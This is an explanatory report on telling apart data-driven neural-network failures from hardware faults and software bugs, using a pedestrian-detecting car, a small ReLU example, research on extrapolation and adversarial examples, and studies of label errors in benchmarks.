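# Telling data-driven failures of neural networks apart from hardware faults and software bugs

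## Failures, faults and the parts of a neural-network system

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers. Engineers collect a large set of examples and run a program that adjusts the numbers until the function's outputs fit them, rather than writing the function's rules themselves. Cars use neural networks to find people and vehicles in camera images, and chatbots use them to produce text. Like any computer system, a system built around a network can go wrong because a chip computes a wrong result or because a programmer made a mistake. It can also go wrong when the chips and code are correct, because the function fitted to the data is wrong for some inputs. These causes need different repairs. For example, replacing a chip will not fix errors that occur because the developers collected no pictures of snow.

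Suppose a car uses a neural network to detect people on the road so that it can brake for them. On a snowy evening, a woman steps off the kerb. The camera records her clearly, but the network fails to detect her and the car drives on.

A hardware fault could explain why a network misses a person in falling snow. In *Hardware faults that matter*, Qutub, Geissler and colleagues (2022) deliberately flipped single bits in the memory of object-detection networks. In one of their street scenes, a single flip removed every detection the network had made without the fault. A software bug could also explain the miss, such as code that swaps the red and blue channels before passing images to the network. Or the developers may have photographed streets only in sunshine, so that nothing in their process trained the network to detect a person in falling snow.

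The car's log would look much the same each time, with a picture of a person and no detection. *An Analysis of ISO 26262* (2017), a study of the main safety standard for car electronics, argues more generally that faults peculiar to machine learning, such as those in the training set, can only raise the rate of wrong outputs, and that most ordinary software also fails by giving a wrong output for some input.

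### From fault to failure

*Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004), the standard account in dependable computing, distinguishes failures, errors and faults. A failure is the event in which a system's service departs from correct service. An error is a part of the system's state that may lead to a failure. A fault is the "adjudged or hypothesized cause" of an error.

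A fault can lie dormant for years. Code that mishandles very bright images causes no error until it receives one and the fault becomes active. The resulting error causes more errors as the computation continues, until the component passes a wrong result to the next one. In the car, a flipped bit changes one number inside the network, which makes the numbers computed from it wrong. The list of detections then comes out empty, and the braking module acts on that list.

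Many errors never cause a failure. According to Avižienis and colleagues, this can happen because the system has redundancy that makes up for the error, or because a later value overwrites the wrong one or nothing uses it. A camera that takes thirty pictures a second provides such redundancy. If the network misses a person in one picture, a tracking program can carry the detection over from the previous one. Qutub and colleagues allowed for this in their video tests by looking for wrong detections that persisted in about 10 of 15 frames, which span half a second of driving.

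The 2004 scheme applies at every level, so a component's failure is a fault for the system around it. This is consistent but confusing in a discussion of cars, so it is easier to keep *failure* for the behaviour of the whole car and call the network's empty list an *error*. For neural networks, it also matters that Avižienis and colleagues measure failure against what the system is for, which the written specification may describe badly. A system can meet its specification exactly and still fail, in which case the fault is in the specification. They accept that failures can therefore be "subjective and disputable".

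Their definition does not specify how far back to trace the causes of a failure. The network missed the woman because its weights were wrong, the weights were wrong because the training pictures contained no snow, and the pictures contained no snow because collection ended in September. The *root cause* is the earliest condition that, if corrected, would have prevented the failure and would prevent it from happening again. *A Survey on Failure Analysis and Fault Injection in AI Systems* (Yu, Tan and colleagues, 2024) defines a fault as the root cause of a failure, so it does not distinguish between the two terms.

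Standards bodies also disagree about these words. Electropedia's *fault* (2015), an entry in the online vocabulary of the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), defines a fault as an inability to perform that results from a failure or from an earlier deficiency in, say, design or manufacture. Electropedia's entry for *failure* accordingly defines a failure as an event that results in a fault. Lundteigen and Rausand, in *Failures and Failure Classification*, teach engineering students the same order, with error first, then failure, then fault. The IEC's own standard for safety electronics, IEC 61508, differs from its vocabulary. In the wording that the OPC Foundation reproduces, a fault is an abnormal condition that may cause a loss of capability, so the fault again comes before the loss of capability. CCAM Taxonomy's *Fault* (2025), from a European glossary for automated driving,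 reports much the same meaning for ISO 26262. Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, notes the inconsistency and follows a software-engineering vocabulary in which an error, possibly a human slip, appears as a fault in the software, and the fault can then produce a failure. Anyone comparing two incident reports should check which order each one uses. From here on, this report uses the 2004 order of fault, error, failure.

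### What the system consists of

The first ingredient is data, which for the car means photographs of streets. People label the photographs, usually by drawing a box around each object and naming it. The second is the network's structure, which fixes how many simple units it has and how they connect. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by adjustable numbers called weights, adds the products and passes on a simple function of the sum. A network can have millions or billions of weights.

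A *training program* uses the data, the labels and the structure to compute values for the weights. The structure and weights together are the *trained model*, which in practice is a file. The car contains this file, software that prepares camera images and runs the model on them, and chips that do the arithmetic. The training program usually stays in the developer's data centre, so a mistake in it can produce a bad model even when the software in the car is correct.

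Training is a search. The developers choose a *loss*, a formula that gives a large number when the network's output is far from the label and a small one when it is close. For *n* examples, with images $x_i$ and labels $y_i$, the training program looks for weights $w$ that make the average loss small:

$$L(w) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell\big(f(x_i; w),\, y_i\big)$$

Here $f(x_i; w)$ is the network's output for image $x_i$, and $\ell$ is the loss on that image. The program starts with random weights. It works out whether slightly increasing each weight would raise or lower the loss, then moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers it. It repeats these two steps a very large number of times.

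A low average loss can hide failures on rare inputs. A common loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to the correct label. If a picture shows a pedestrian and the network gives "pedestrian" a probability of 0.9, the loss is about 0.1. If it gives 0.01, the loss is about 4.6. In an invented example, 10 of 100,000 pictures show a pedestrian in snow, and the network gives "pedestrian" a probability of 0.01 for each of them. Together, these ten pictures add less than 0.0005 to the average loss, so the developers would see a very good score even though the network misses every pedestrian in snow. Situations missing from the data do not affect the average at all.

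In ordinary software, a programmer starts from a statement of what the program should do, and a reviewer can check the code against it. No one can write such a statement for detecting pedestrians, because no one knows a rule for deciding from the brightness of several million pixels whether an image shows a person. *Engineering problems in machine learning systems* (2019) concludes that a trained model has no design specification, and that this is unavoidable for high-performance models because engineers cannot set so many parameters by hand. Engineers can design the training data, which the paper calls a large, indirect part of the specification. They can also write requirements around the model. The paper's examples are a table of how the data should be distributed and a table of permitted confusions between classes such as pedestrian and vehicle. Such tables set rates but do not specify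 what the network should answer for the picture of the woman in the snow, so someone has to look at the picture to find out whether the answer was wrong.

### Hardware faults, software bugs and data-driven causes

A *hardware fault* is a physical defect or disturbance that makes a chip, memory or link give a wrong result. Computers store a weight as a pattern of bits, some of which affect its value far more than others. In the common 32-bit format, flipping the highest bit of the exponent turns a weight of 0.5 into roughly 1.7 × 10³⁸, which can dominate every later calculation. Most flips have little effect. Across the detectors and image sets that Qutub and colleagues tested, a random flip in a weight silently changed the detections in 1.5 to 4.2% of cases, and a flip in an intermediate value did so in 0.4 to 1.8%. These rates apply once a bit has flipped; the experiment did not measure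 how often bits flip in a car on the road.

A *software bug* is code or configuration that does not do what its developers intended. The faults that Yu and colleagues collect from the literature include wrong path settings that keep the right model from loading. A car with that bug might keep running last year's model. The network's arithmetic would be correct, and developers studying the new model would find nothing wrong with it.

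A *data-driven cause* is a root cause in the data, the labels, the training objective or the way the model generalises, while the code and hardware work as intended. *nn-dependability-kit* (Cheng, Huang and Nührenberg, 2018) gives an artificial example in which developers collect data only in sunny weather for a vehicle that must also drive in snow.

The boundaries depend on what the developers intended, and the published categories do not always follow them. Yu and colleagues, for example, use "data fault" both for text that arrives in the wrong encoding and for a world that no longer matches the training data. Under the definitions above, the wrong encoding is normally a software bug, because some program sent something its programmers did not intend, while the mismatch with the world is data-driven. Similarly, wrong labels are data-driven if an annotator mistyped them, but result from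 a software bug if a faulty script attached them to the wrong pictures. A single failure may also have several causes, which Avižienis and colleagues report that engineers often find when they examine failures afterwards.

### Random and systematic faults

Safety engineers distinguished random hardware failures from systematic failures long before cars used neural networks. IEC 61508, as Lundteigen and Rausand present it, defines a random hardware failure as one that occurs at a random time and results from degradation of the hardware. A valve wearing out is an example. Engineers can't predict when a particular part will fail, but they can measure how often parts of its type fail and use that rate in calculations. A systematic failure has a deterministic link to its cause, and only a change to the design, the manufacturing process, the procedures or similar factors can eliminate it. For example,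 a valve installed backwards has a systematic fault and will fail every time it is needed.

A systematic failure requires an earlier human mistake and a situation that triggers the failure. Lundteigen and Rausand add that if the situation arises at random, one can argue that the failures occur at random too. Statistics from a large fleet of cars could therefore be misleading. If the fleet misses one pedestrian every few million kilometres, the misses look like failures of a part with a low failure rate, though a car might miss the same pedestrian every time under the same conditions.

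Different kinds of fault need different protection. Engineers duplicate equipment to protect against random faults, since two identical chips seldom suffer the same disturbance at the same moment. Avižienis and colleagues point out that identical copies do not help against a design mistake that shows up reliably, and that the copies then need separate designs. Two working chips with the same weights will both miss the woman in the snow, so a circuit that compares their outputs will not detect the error.

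Hardware faults can be systematic as well as random. A mistake in a processor's design, for example, is a systematic hardware fault. A fault that occurs at random can also have lasting effects, as when a memory bit fails and then stays stuck, corrupting every later picture. Khlaaf calls software failures systematic and warns against measuring the safety of software or machine learning with methods that assume random breakdowns. A trained model with fixed weights resembles a design mistake in one respect, since the same picture will ordinarily produce the same miss, but engineers dispute whether its failures should be classed as systematic.

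### The claim of 2018

In November 2018, Cheng, Huang and Nührenberg of fortiss, a research institute of the state of Bavaria, published a paper on an open-source toolbox for engineering neural networks in safety-critical systems. Its setting is automated driving. In one sentence of the introduction, they state that undesired behaviour, such as a failure to identify pedestrians, can have a root cause that is independent of hardware faults and programming errors and "can solely reside in the data-driven engineering process". Their example is unexpected extrapolation between training data that the network classifies correctly.

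The word "can" makes this a claim about what is possible, so one clear case would prove it. It doesn't show how often such failures happen or whether they outnumber the others. Cheng and colleagues did not test the claim experimentally. They use it to motivate the toolbox, whose safety argument starts from the assumption that hardware and software are free of faults.

The researchers' main worked example is a highway function. A network receives up to ten boxes around detected vehicles and picks the vehicle that the car's cruise control should follow. With eight vehicles in view, an answer of "nine" or "ten" would point to a vehicle that does not exist. Their analysis tool can prove within seconds that the network never gives such an answer, so the example only illustrates what a learned error might look like. A second example, on traffic signs, includes an actual error. The network recognised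 an "end of no overtaking" sign with a confidence of 100%. When the researchers added random noise to the picture, the confidence fell to 16.6% and the network chose another class. The noise can explain this result without a broken chip or a coding mistake. Still, this is one wrong output on a deliberately altered picture, and the researchers did not trace a failure of a car to it.

The car industry had separately reached a similar conclusion. According to the *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021), the engineers who revised ISO 26262 between 2016 and 2018 saw that the limitations of a piece of equipment could endanger people even when none of the vehicle's systems had failed. This led to a separate standard on the safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF). *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), a safety case for a pedestrian emergency brake, explains that ISO 26262 covers hazards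 from malfunction, while SOTIF covers hazards from the intended function itself. The SOTIF term for the underlying weakness is a *functional insufficiency*. One example in *STEAM & MoSAFE* (2023) is an object detector that finds too few of the obstacles in front of it. A *triggering condition* is the combination of circumstances, such as dusk and snow, that turns the weakness into a dangerous output.

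Cheng and colleagues were more specific about where the weakness comes from. In their example, the labels are right and the network classifies the training pictures correctly, but it gives a wrong answer for an input somewhere between them. Developers would find this harder to notice than missing snow, which they could spot by going through the photographs.

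## How a network can be wrong between examples it has learned correctly

Four simple units are enough to reproduce the kind of error that Cheng and colleagues had in mind. Each one is a *rectified linear unit*, or ReLU. It passes on its weighted sum if that is positive, and zero otherwise:

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(z) = \max(0, z)$$

For any number x, either ReLU(x) or ReLU(−x) equals the size of x without its sign, and the other is zero. Their sum is therefore |x|. A small network can consist of two such units for x, two more for y, and an adjustable constant *b*, called a bias:

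$$f(x,y) = \mathrm{ReLU}(x) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-x) - \mathrm{ReLU}(y) - \mathrm{ReLU}(-y) + b = |x| - |y| + b$$

Suppose the output must be positive at (1, 0) and (−1, 0) and negative at (0, 1) and (0, −1). With b = −0.5, the output at (1, 0) is 1 − 0 − 0.5 = 0.5, which has the right sign. The same arithmetic gives the rest of this table:

| Input | Required sign | Output with b = −0.5 | Output with b = +0.5 |
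|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | positive | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| (−1, 0) | positive | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| (0, 1) | negative | −1.5 | −0.5 |
| (0, −1) | negative | −1.5 | −0.5 |
| (0, 0) | no label | −0.5 | 0.5 |

Both networks get all four examples right, as would any network with b between −1 and 1. The two networks disagree at the origin, (0, 0). The neighbouring examples don't determine which is right, because the origin lies midway between the two positive points and also midway between the two negative ones.

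Neither network has a hardware fault or a software bug. Each computes its formula correctly, the four labels are right, and conditions have not changed since training. A developer who tested either network on the four points would see a perfect score.

### Which network training produces

Training does not settle the matter, because the loss treats the two networks alike. A common way to turn the output into a probability of "positive" is 1/(1 + e^(−f)). With the logarithmic loss from the pedestrian example, and every weight except b held fixed, the average over the four examples is

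$$L(b) = \tfrac{1}{2}\ln\!\left(1 + e^{-(1+b)}\right) + \tfrac{1}{2}\ln\!\left(1 + e^{-(1-b)}\right)$$

Replacing b with −b only swaps the two terms, so both networks in the table have the same loss, about 0.338. The loss is smallest, about 0.313, at b = 0, where the output at the origin is exactly zero, which is a tie.

Real training runs usually stop before they reach the exact minimum. If b starts at +0.5 and training moves it in small steps, b shrinks towards zero from above, so the output at the origin stays positive. If b starts at −0.5, the output stays negative, so the random starting weights can determine its sign.

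The network's answer can also depend on when training stops. Many programs compute each step from a few examples instead of the whole set. Suppose b starts at zero and the program uses one example at a time, with a step size of 0.1. A step on (1, 0) raises b to about 0.027, and a step on (0, 1) then lowers it to about −0.0005. The answer at the origin is therefore positive if training stops after the first step and negative if it stops after the second.

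Even a tie between labels could be dangerous in a car. Xu, Ruan and Huang (2020), in *Towards the Quantification of Safety Risks in Deep Neural Networks*, use the term "uncertainty example" for an input that a person finds easy to classify but for which the network gives no label a clear lead. They worry that a car might hand back control in such a scene when the driver has stopped concentrating, assuming that the car can cope.

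The four examples don't determine which network is wrong. If the developers add the origin to their data with a positive label, the network with b = −0.5 is wrong. A written requirement that the output may be positive only where |x| is greater than |y| would instead make the network with b = +0.5 wrong. Developers can add such examples or requirements only for situations they have recorded or thought of.

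### Why a low average loss does not limit a particular error

The two networks in the table are only slightly wrong or slightly right at the origin, but a network can have a much lower training loss and still make a much larger error there. With b = −0.5, multiplying the whole formula by 20 gives outputs of 10 at the positive examples and −30 at the negative ones, and the average loss falls to about 0.00002. The output at the origin is −10, so the predicted probability of "positive" there is about 0.00005. The same change with b = +0.5 gives the same average loss but a probability of 0.99995 at the origin. If the right answer there is "positive", the scaled network with b = −0.5 has a loss of about 10 at that point, over 400,000 times its training average.

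Extra units remove any limit. Let u = x + y, and consider the sum

$$T(u) = \mathrm{ReLU}(u + 0.5) - 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(u) + \mathrm{ReLU}(u - 0.5)$$

This function, T, is shaped like a tent. It equals 0.5 at u = 0 and zero wherever u is at least 0.5 away from zero. All four training points have u = 1 or u = −1, so adding 1,000 × T to the network raises the output at the origin by 500 but changes neither the outputs at the training points nor the average loss. Training seldom produces anything so extreme, but nothing in the average loss prevents it.

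Developers normally keep some labelled examples out of training and test the network on them to estimate how often it is wrong. If the average loss on the test examples is 0.01, at most one in a hundred of them can have a loss of 1 or more, because losses are never negative. If the test examples resemble what the car will meet, large errors should be about as rare on the road. But, as with the pedestrians in snow, developers can't tell from the average which inputs have the large errors.

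### Straight pieces that continue without limit

The four-unit network follows a different straight-line formula in each quarter of the plane. Where x and y are both positive, its output is x − y + b, and where x is negative and y positive, it is −x − y + b. Larger ReLU networks have the same structure with many more regions. *Exactness at Inference* (Rocha, Dutra and colleagues, 2026) uses this structure to explain errors both between the training examples and beyond them.

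Between examples, the network's output follows a straight line, while the function it should match may curve. Suppose the target is x² and the network is exactly right at x = 0 and x = 1, with one straight piece in between. At x = 0.5 it returns 0.5, but the correct value is 0.25. The gap between a curve and a straight line joining two of its points is at most h²/8 times the largest absolute value of the curve's second derivative between them, where h is the distance between the points in x. Halving h cuts this bound to a quarter.

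More data can considerably reduce errors between examples. Rocha and colleagues trained networks of fixed size to match x² between −3 and 3. When they increased the number of examples from 5 to 150, the error fell from 0.399 to 0.052, although the number of bends the network used rose only from 10 to 12. The extra examples helped mostly by putting the bends in better places.

Beyond the range of the training examples, no data shapes the network's bends, and the last straight piece continues forever. A ReLU network trained on x² up to x = 3 has a slope of roughly 6 there and continues along the line 6x − 9. At x = 6 it returns about 27 instead of 36, and at x = 100 about 591 instead of 10,000. Smoother units don't necessarily help. Rocha and colleagues also trained a network of 64 GELUs, a smooth relative of the ReLU that is standard in language models. At x = 200, it returned about 1,100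 instead of 40,000.

A ReLU network's straight pieces don't limit its accuracy when the correct function also consists of straight pieces and the training data covers all its corners. For example, a ReLU network trained on |x| over a range that includes zero has almost no error outside that range. Likewise, if the true rule for the four points were |x| − |y| − 0.5, the network with b = −0.5 would be right everywhere in the plane.

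Rocha and colleagues argue from cases like these that a model generalises outside its training data only if its internal form matches the process that produced the data. This claim is broad, but the measurements above come from small networks with one input. They restrict the runaway errors to networks with unbounded outputs and no normalisation, a step that keeps internal values within a usual range. They also cite work by Kang and colleagues on networks with many inputs, whose outputs tend towards a constant as the inputs become less familiar. Engineers might find such a constant harder to spot than an absurdly large number, because it can look like an ordinary answer.

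### Interpolation and extrapolation

Cheng and colleagues wrote of "extrapolation between" training data, an odd phrase because extrapolation usually means going beyond the data. Under the common geometric definition, a prediction is interpolation if the input lies inside the *convex hull* of the training points and extrapolation if it lies outside. The hull is the set of all weighted averages of the points, with nonnegative weights that add up to one. For the four points, it is a diamond with a point at each corner. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* (2020) states this definition and says its authors had found no earlier one in machine learning.

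The origin is the midpoint of (1, 0) and (−1, 0), so a wrong answer there is an error of interpolation. The point (1, 1) lies outside the diamond, but the output there is also b, so the two networks disagree in the same way. *Interpolation, Extrapolation, Hyperpolation* (2024) distinguishes two ways of going outside the data. If the training data are only (1, 0) and (−1, 0), reaching (3, 0) is extrapolation, because it continues along the line through those points. Reaching (0, 1) is hyperpolation, because it requires a direction in which the data never varied.

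Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021) argue in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* that with more than about 100 dimensions, a new input almost never falls inside the convex hull of the training examples. An image has one dimension for each brightness value it contains, so even a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072, and almost all new images fall outside the hull.

The reason is that nearly all the volume of a high-dimensional shape lies close to its surface. In a ball with 100 dimensions, the outer 5% of the radius contains over 99% of the volume. Balestriero and colleagues cite a theorem for points spread evenly through a ball with *d* dimensions. A new point is likely to fall inside the hull only once the number of examples exceeds about

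$$\frac{2^{d/2}}{d}$$

This is about 50 examples for 20 dimensions and 11 trillion for 100. These figures are rough because the theorem describes the limit as the number of dimensions grows.

Balestriero and colleagues also tested real pictures. A trained image network turned each picture into 512 numbers, from which they chose 10, 20 or 30 at random. They then counted how many test pictures fell inside the hull of the training pictures:

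| Image collection | 10 numbers | 20 numbers | 30 numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 95% | 52% | 14% |
| CIFAR (small photographs) | 92% | 21% | 0% |
| ImageNet (larger photographs) | 90% | 26% | 1% |

They conclude that networks in use almost always extrapolate, often very successfully, and that the hull is a poor guide to whether a network will be right. Researchers also use "interpolates" in a different sense, to mean that a network's training loss is zero.

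The main objection is about which space to draw the hull in. A bend in a mountain road lies off the straight line between the villages on either side, but a traveller following the road still passes through it. Balestriero and colleagues anticipated this point and showed that even when data lies on a single winding curve, the hull needs enormous numbers of examples to contain new points if the curve winds through many dimensions. Bonnasse-Gahot (2022), in *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, replies that one should measure along the road. He used a second network to compress the 128 numbers in the last hidden layer of small image networks. Eight numbers, or even four, preserved nearly all the accuracy, and most test pictures fell inside the hull in that compressed space.

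Other researchers defend using the original hull. *Extrapolation Frameworks in Cognitive Psychology Suitable for Study of Image Classification Models* (2021) argues that a test picture must change substantially to reach the hull, and that these changes affect the objects shown. *Deep Learning Generalization and the Convex Hull of Training Sets* (2021) puts extrapolation for CIFAR-10 at about 27% of the hull's diameter, but describes the pictures as not too far outside the hull. *Over-parameterization* (2022) finds significant extrapolation even in a space of 64 learned features. That result is compatible with Bonnasse-Gahot's, since only about half of his test pictures stayed inside the hull when he kept 16 numbers instead of eight.

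With 16 numbers, Bonnasse-Gahot could also compare pictures inside and outside the hull. Distance to the nearest training picture predicted mistakes more reliably than whether a picture lay inside the hull. The network was likely to label a picture correctly if it was just outside the hull but close to a training example, and less likely to if it was inside but far from any example. *Modeling Generalization in Machine Learning* (2020) had suggested this possibility, but also argued that points outside the hull are usually harder in practice. Bonnasse-Gahot tested only simple networks on digits and small photographs, and one combination did not fit the pattern under some measures of distance.

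The hull is therefore of little use to someone investigating a missed pedestrian. The training data could still be the cause even if the picture lies inside the hull. Lying outside it is not unusual, because most pictures that the network handles correctly do too. A large distance from every training example is better evidence of a data-driven cause, and some monitors check for a similar lack of resemblance to the training data while the system runs.

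*Into the danger zone* (2026) proves that an approximation of certain smooth functions of very many variables can remain accurate beyond the region that supplied the data. The method requires knowing in advance how the function's behaviour differs from one variable to another. Nobody knows this for the function that a pedestrian detector has to learn, whose variables are the pixels of an image.

### Errors next to correct answers

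Closeness to a correct example offers less protection than Bonnasse-Gahot's results might suggest. In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) credit a 2014 paper by Szegedy and colleagues with discovering that a change too small for people to notice could make an image network give a different answer. Researchers call the altered picture an *adversarial example*. In 2015, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy proposed that the networks' local linearity caused these errors. By 2018, Madry and colleagues were using adversarial training, which searches for such pictures and trains the network on them with the correct labels.

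Simple arithmetic supports the idea about linearity. In an invented example, a picture has 3,072 values between 0 and 1, and within one straight piece the network gives each value a weight of 0.05 or −0.05. Someone changes every value by 8/255, or about 0.03, always in the direction that raises the output. Each change raises the output by about 0.0016, and together they raise it by about 4.8. If the directions are random, most of the changes cancel and the output typically moves by about 0.09. A deliberate search can therefore find errors that random noise of the same size would almost never cause.

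Human judgement determines whether the network's answer to the altered picture is an error. In the main case that Xu and colleagues describe, a person gives the picture the same label as before, but the network confidently gives it a different one. They also include pictures that a person can no longer label but the network labels with confidence. The network can also make the opposite mistake, keeping its old answer when the picture has changed enough for a person to label it differently.

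Researchers measure resistance by *robust accuracy*, the share of test pictures that a network classifies correctly both unchanged and under every permitted change. For CIFAR-10, the usual limit is a change of 8/255 to each pixel value. No one can try every change, so researchers run a set of strong attacks called AutoAttack. This may overestimate robust accuracy, since a better attack could find more errors. A proof covering all permitted changes would remove that doubt.

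Salvatore and colleagues report a standard network with 94.78% accuracy on unaltered CIFAR-10 pictures and a robust accuracy of 0%. For every test picture that the network classified correctly, the attacks found an altered version within the limit that it misclassified. Adversarial training has raised robust accuracy considerably. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compares 186 networks trained to resist attack, all published by 2024. The most robust of these for CIFAR-10 at the usual limit has 93.6% ordinary accuracy and 75.28% robust accuracy, so attacks still succeed on about one in five of the pictures it first classifies correctly. Its ordinary accuracy is also 5.9 percentage points below that of the best network without such training.

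The weakness appears in so many networks, built by so many groups, that a shared bug or chip fault is an implausible explanation. It is less clear why it persists. Salvatore and colleagues studied the region of all images to which a network confidently gives one label. By one of their estimates, natural pictures of one kind vary in roughly 20 independent ways, but the region for one label in a standard CIFAR-10 network spreads across about 3,060 of the 3,072 dimensions of the image space. Such a large region passes close to almost any picture, including pictures that belong under other labels. Across 18 networks, those with smaller regions had higher robust accuracy. This is consistent with large regions causing the errors, although a correlation can't establish that they do.

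Even robust networks can disagree with one another as the two four-point networks do. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, took four adversarially trained classifiers that labeled 71.0 to 79.7% of ordinary test pictures correctly. They used an image generator to find 1,008 pictures that one classifier would confidently label as, say, a lion and another as a race car, then asked 60 people to choose between the two labels. A person's answer matched the majority choice of the other participants about 86% of the time and each classifier's prediction about half the time.

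The average agreement with people across all four classifiers had to be 50%, because the two in each pair disagreed on every picture and exactly one of them matched each person's choice. A better test used 17 other robust networks that were not used to make the pictures. They agreed with people 67.3% of the time, while people agreed with one another 81.3% of the time. The researchers had searched for difficult pictures, so these rates do not apply to ordinary photographs. But they suggest that adversarially trained networks still disagree about some pictures on which most people would give the same answer.

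Adversarial examples show that wrong answers exist close to correct ones, but they don't show how often ordinary driving will produce one. A car is unlikely to meet the exact pattern of tiny changes that an attack computes. Changes in the weather are a more natural test. When Cheng and colleagues added artificial haze and fog to a collection of traffic-sign pictures, their network's confidence barely fell, but they concluded that it needed improvement against artificial snow and deliberate attacks.

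## Root causes in data, labels and training objectives

Several mistakes in development could leave a traffic-sign network unreliable in snow. The developers may have collected no images of signs in snow, or annotators may have mislabelled signs that snow partly covered. The training loss may have given too little weight to images of rare weather. To choose the right repair, developers need to know how each cause produces a wrong answer and what evidence would confirm it.

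### Situations missing from the data

If the training images contain no snow, the network's outputs on snowy images depend on how the function fitted to the other images extrapolates. These outputs may still be good enough. *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (Abrecht, Hirsch and colleagues, 2024), a study from the car supplier Bosch, gives the example of a new road sign that requires drivers to stop. The car still stops if the network mistakes the sign for another one that requires stopping.

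Gaps in training data can involve places and equipment as well as weather. In *Strategy to Increase the Safety of a DNN-based Perception for HAD Systems*, Sämann, Schlicht and Hüger (2020) expect a network trained on European-looking cities to be less accurate in Asia. They also expect a different lens or camera angle to reduce accuracy.

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, measured how far accuracy can fall. They trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image network, on the ordinary photographs of ImageNet, then tested them on artificially altered pictures. They did the same with 30 copies of a larger network that had first learned from a much bigger collection. The average accuracies were:

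| Test pictures | ResNet-50 | Larger network, more data |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 75.9% | 86.2% |
| Changed brightness | 60.7% | 72.3% |
| Pixelated | 19.7% | 55.5% |
| Motion blur | 10.0% | 51.5% |
| Changed contrast | 9.1% | 46.2% |

The larger network lost much less accuracy on most of the altered pictures. More varied training pictures could explain this, but so could the network's size.

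Developers can test whether missing data caused an error by adding correctly labelled pictures of the missing situation, such as snow, and retraining with everything else unchanged. For comparison, they should also retrain with the same number of extra ordinary pictures instead. If only the snowy pictures remove the error on new snowy scenes, the gap in the data was a cause.

### Wrong and inconsistent labels

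If a picture of a pedestrian has the label "road", training on it lowers the probability the network gives to "pedestrian". Occasional mistakes do little harm when correct labels on similar pictures outnumber them. Suppose 100 nearly identical pictures show a person in a wheelchair, and annotators label 80 of them "person" and 20 "vehicle". If the network gives all 100 the same probabilities, the average loss is lowest when "person" has a probability of 0.8, so its most likely answer is still correct. But if unclear instructions lead the annotators to label 60 of the pictures "vehicle", the loss is lowest when "vehicle" has a probability of 0.6, and the network learns the annotators' mistake.

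Large networks can also memorise individual wrong labels. Goswami, Sanil and colleagues note in *AQuA* (2023) that such networks can fit even randomly assigned labels perfectly.

Wrong labels in test data cause a different problem, because developers count correct answers as errors. Researchers had paid less attention to this until Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, searched ten widely used test sets of images, text and sound. Their method flagged an example when a network that had not trained on it gave its label a low probability compared with another class. Five paid online workers then checked each flagged example, except in the two largest sets, where they checked only a sample. A label counted as wrong if fewer than three of the five workers agreed with it.

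The workers confirmed about half of the flagged errors, which gave an average error rate of at least 3.3% across the ten sets. They confirmed 2,916 errors among 50,000 ImageNet pictures, or about 6%. Experts later checked a sample of pictures that the method had not flagged and judged 16% of those labels wrong, which put the total closer to 20%. More than half of these additional errors involved pictures that showed two of the classes.

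Correcting the labels hardly changed the overall ranking of 34 ImageNet networks. But on just the pictures whose labels were corrected, NASNet fell from first place to 29th, while ResNet-18, a much smaller network, rose from last to first. Northcutt and colleagues suggest that larger networks had learned to reproduce systematic labelling mistakes, even on pictures outside their training data. The choice of pictures may exaggerate the effect, because the candidate corrections came from a ResNet-50, which has a similar architecture to ResNet-18.

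More recent work suggests checking the label early when investigating a persistent error. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (Guo, 2026) compared ImageNet's labels with a new set of human annotations. By that standard, 11.1% of all labels were wrong, compared with 61% of the labels on pictures that all 66 networks in one group got wrong. Another 26% of those pictures had a correct label but showed several labelled objects. Only 11% had a correct label and showed a single object. For 86% of pictures, an earlier set of human annotations agreed with the new one on whether the label was right, so these percentages depend partly on who checks the labels.

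Tests of language models have similar problems. Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, asked physicists to review questions that OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol had apparently failed on every attempt. For three tests built from existing physics problems, the physicists blamed the question, the reference answer or the grading for 148 of 152 failures, and the model for four. One automatic grader gave no credit for an answer algebraically identical to the reference. On HLE-Physics, a harder test, the model's score rose from 47.3% to 78.7% after the review, but the two scores are not directly comparable because the physicists had removed 86 of the 202 questions.

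Such errors can also change how systems rank. *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards* (2026) reports that, among 16 systems that turn questions into database queries, one rose from 14th place to fifth after the labels were corrected.

A label error is a likely explanation for a model's apparent mistake when independent experts change the label and the model's original answer matches the new one. In *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* (2026), experts reviewed 363 disputed labels in a test of word meanings and changed 211. With the new labels, 190 of GPT-5.5's answers went from wrong to right and five from right to wrong. The model could not have memorised these labels, because they did not exist when OpenAI trained it. A panel of models had selected the disputed cases, so some agreement was to be expected, but the experts chose the labels themselves.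 If developers suspect labels in the training data, they also have to correct them, retrain the model and check whether the error disappears.

### Features that predict the label only in the data

D'Amour and colleagues describe a skin-cancer network, reported in 2019, that relied on surgical ink. Doctors had marked the skin around spots they considered cancerous, so ink and cancer appeared together in the training pictures, and weights that responded to the ink lowered the loss. The network would also score well on test pictures from the same clinics, because they would contain the same ink. If it examined patients before a doctor had marked their skin, it could miss the cancer.

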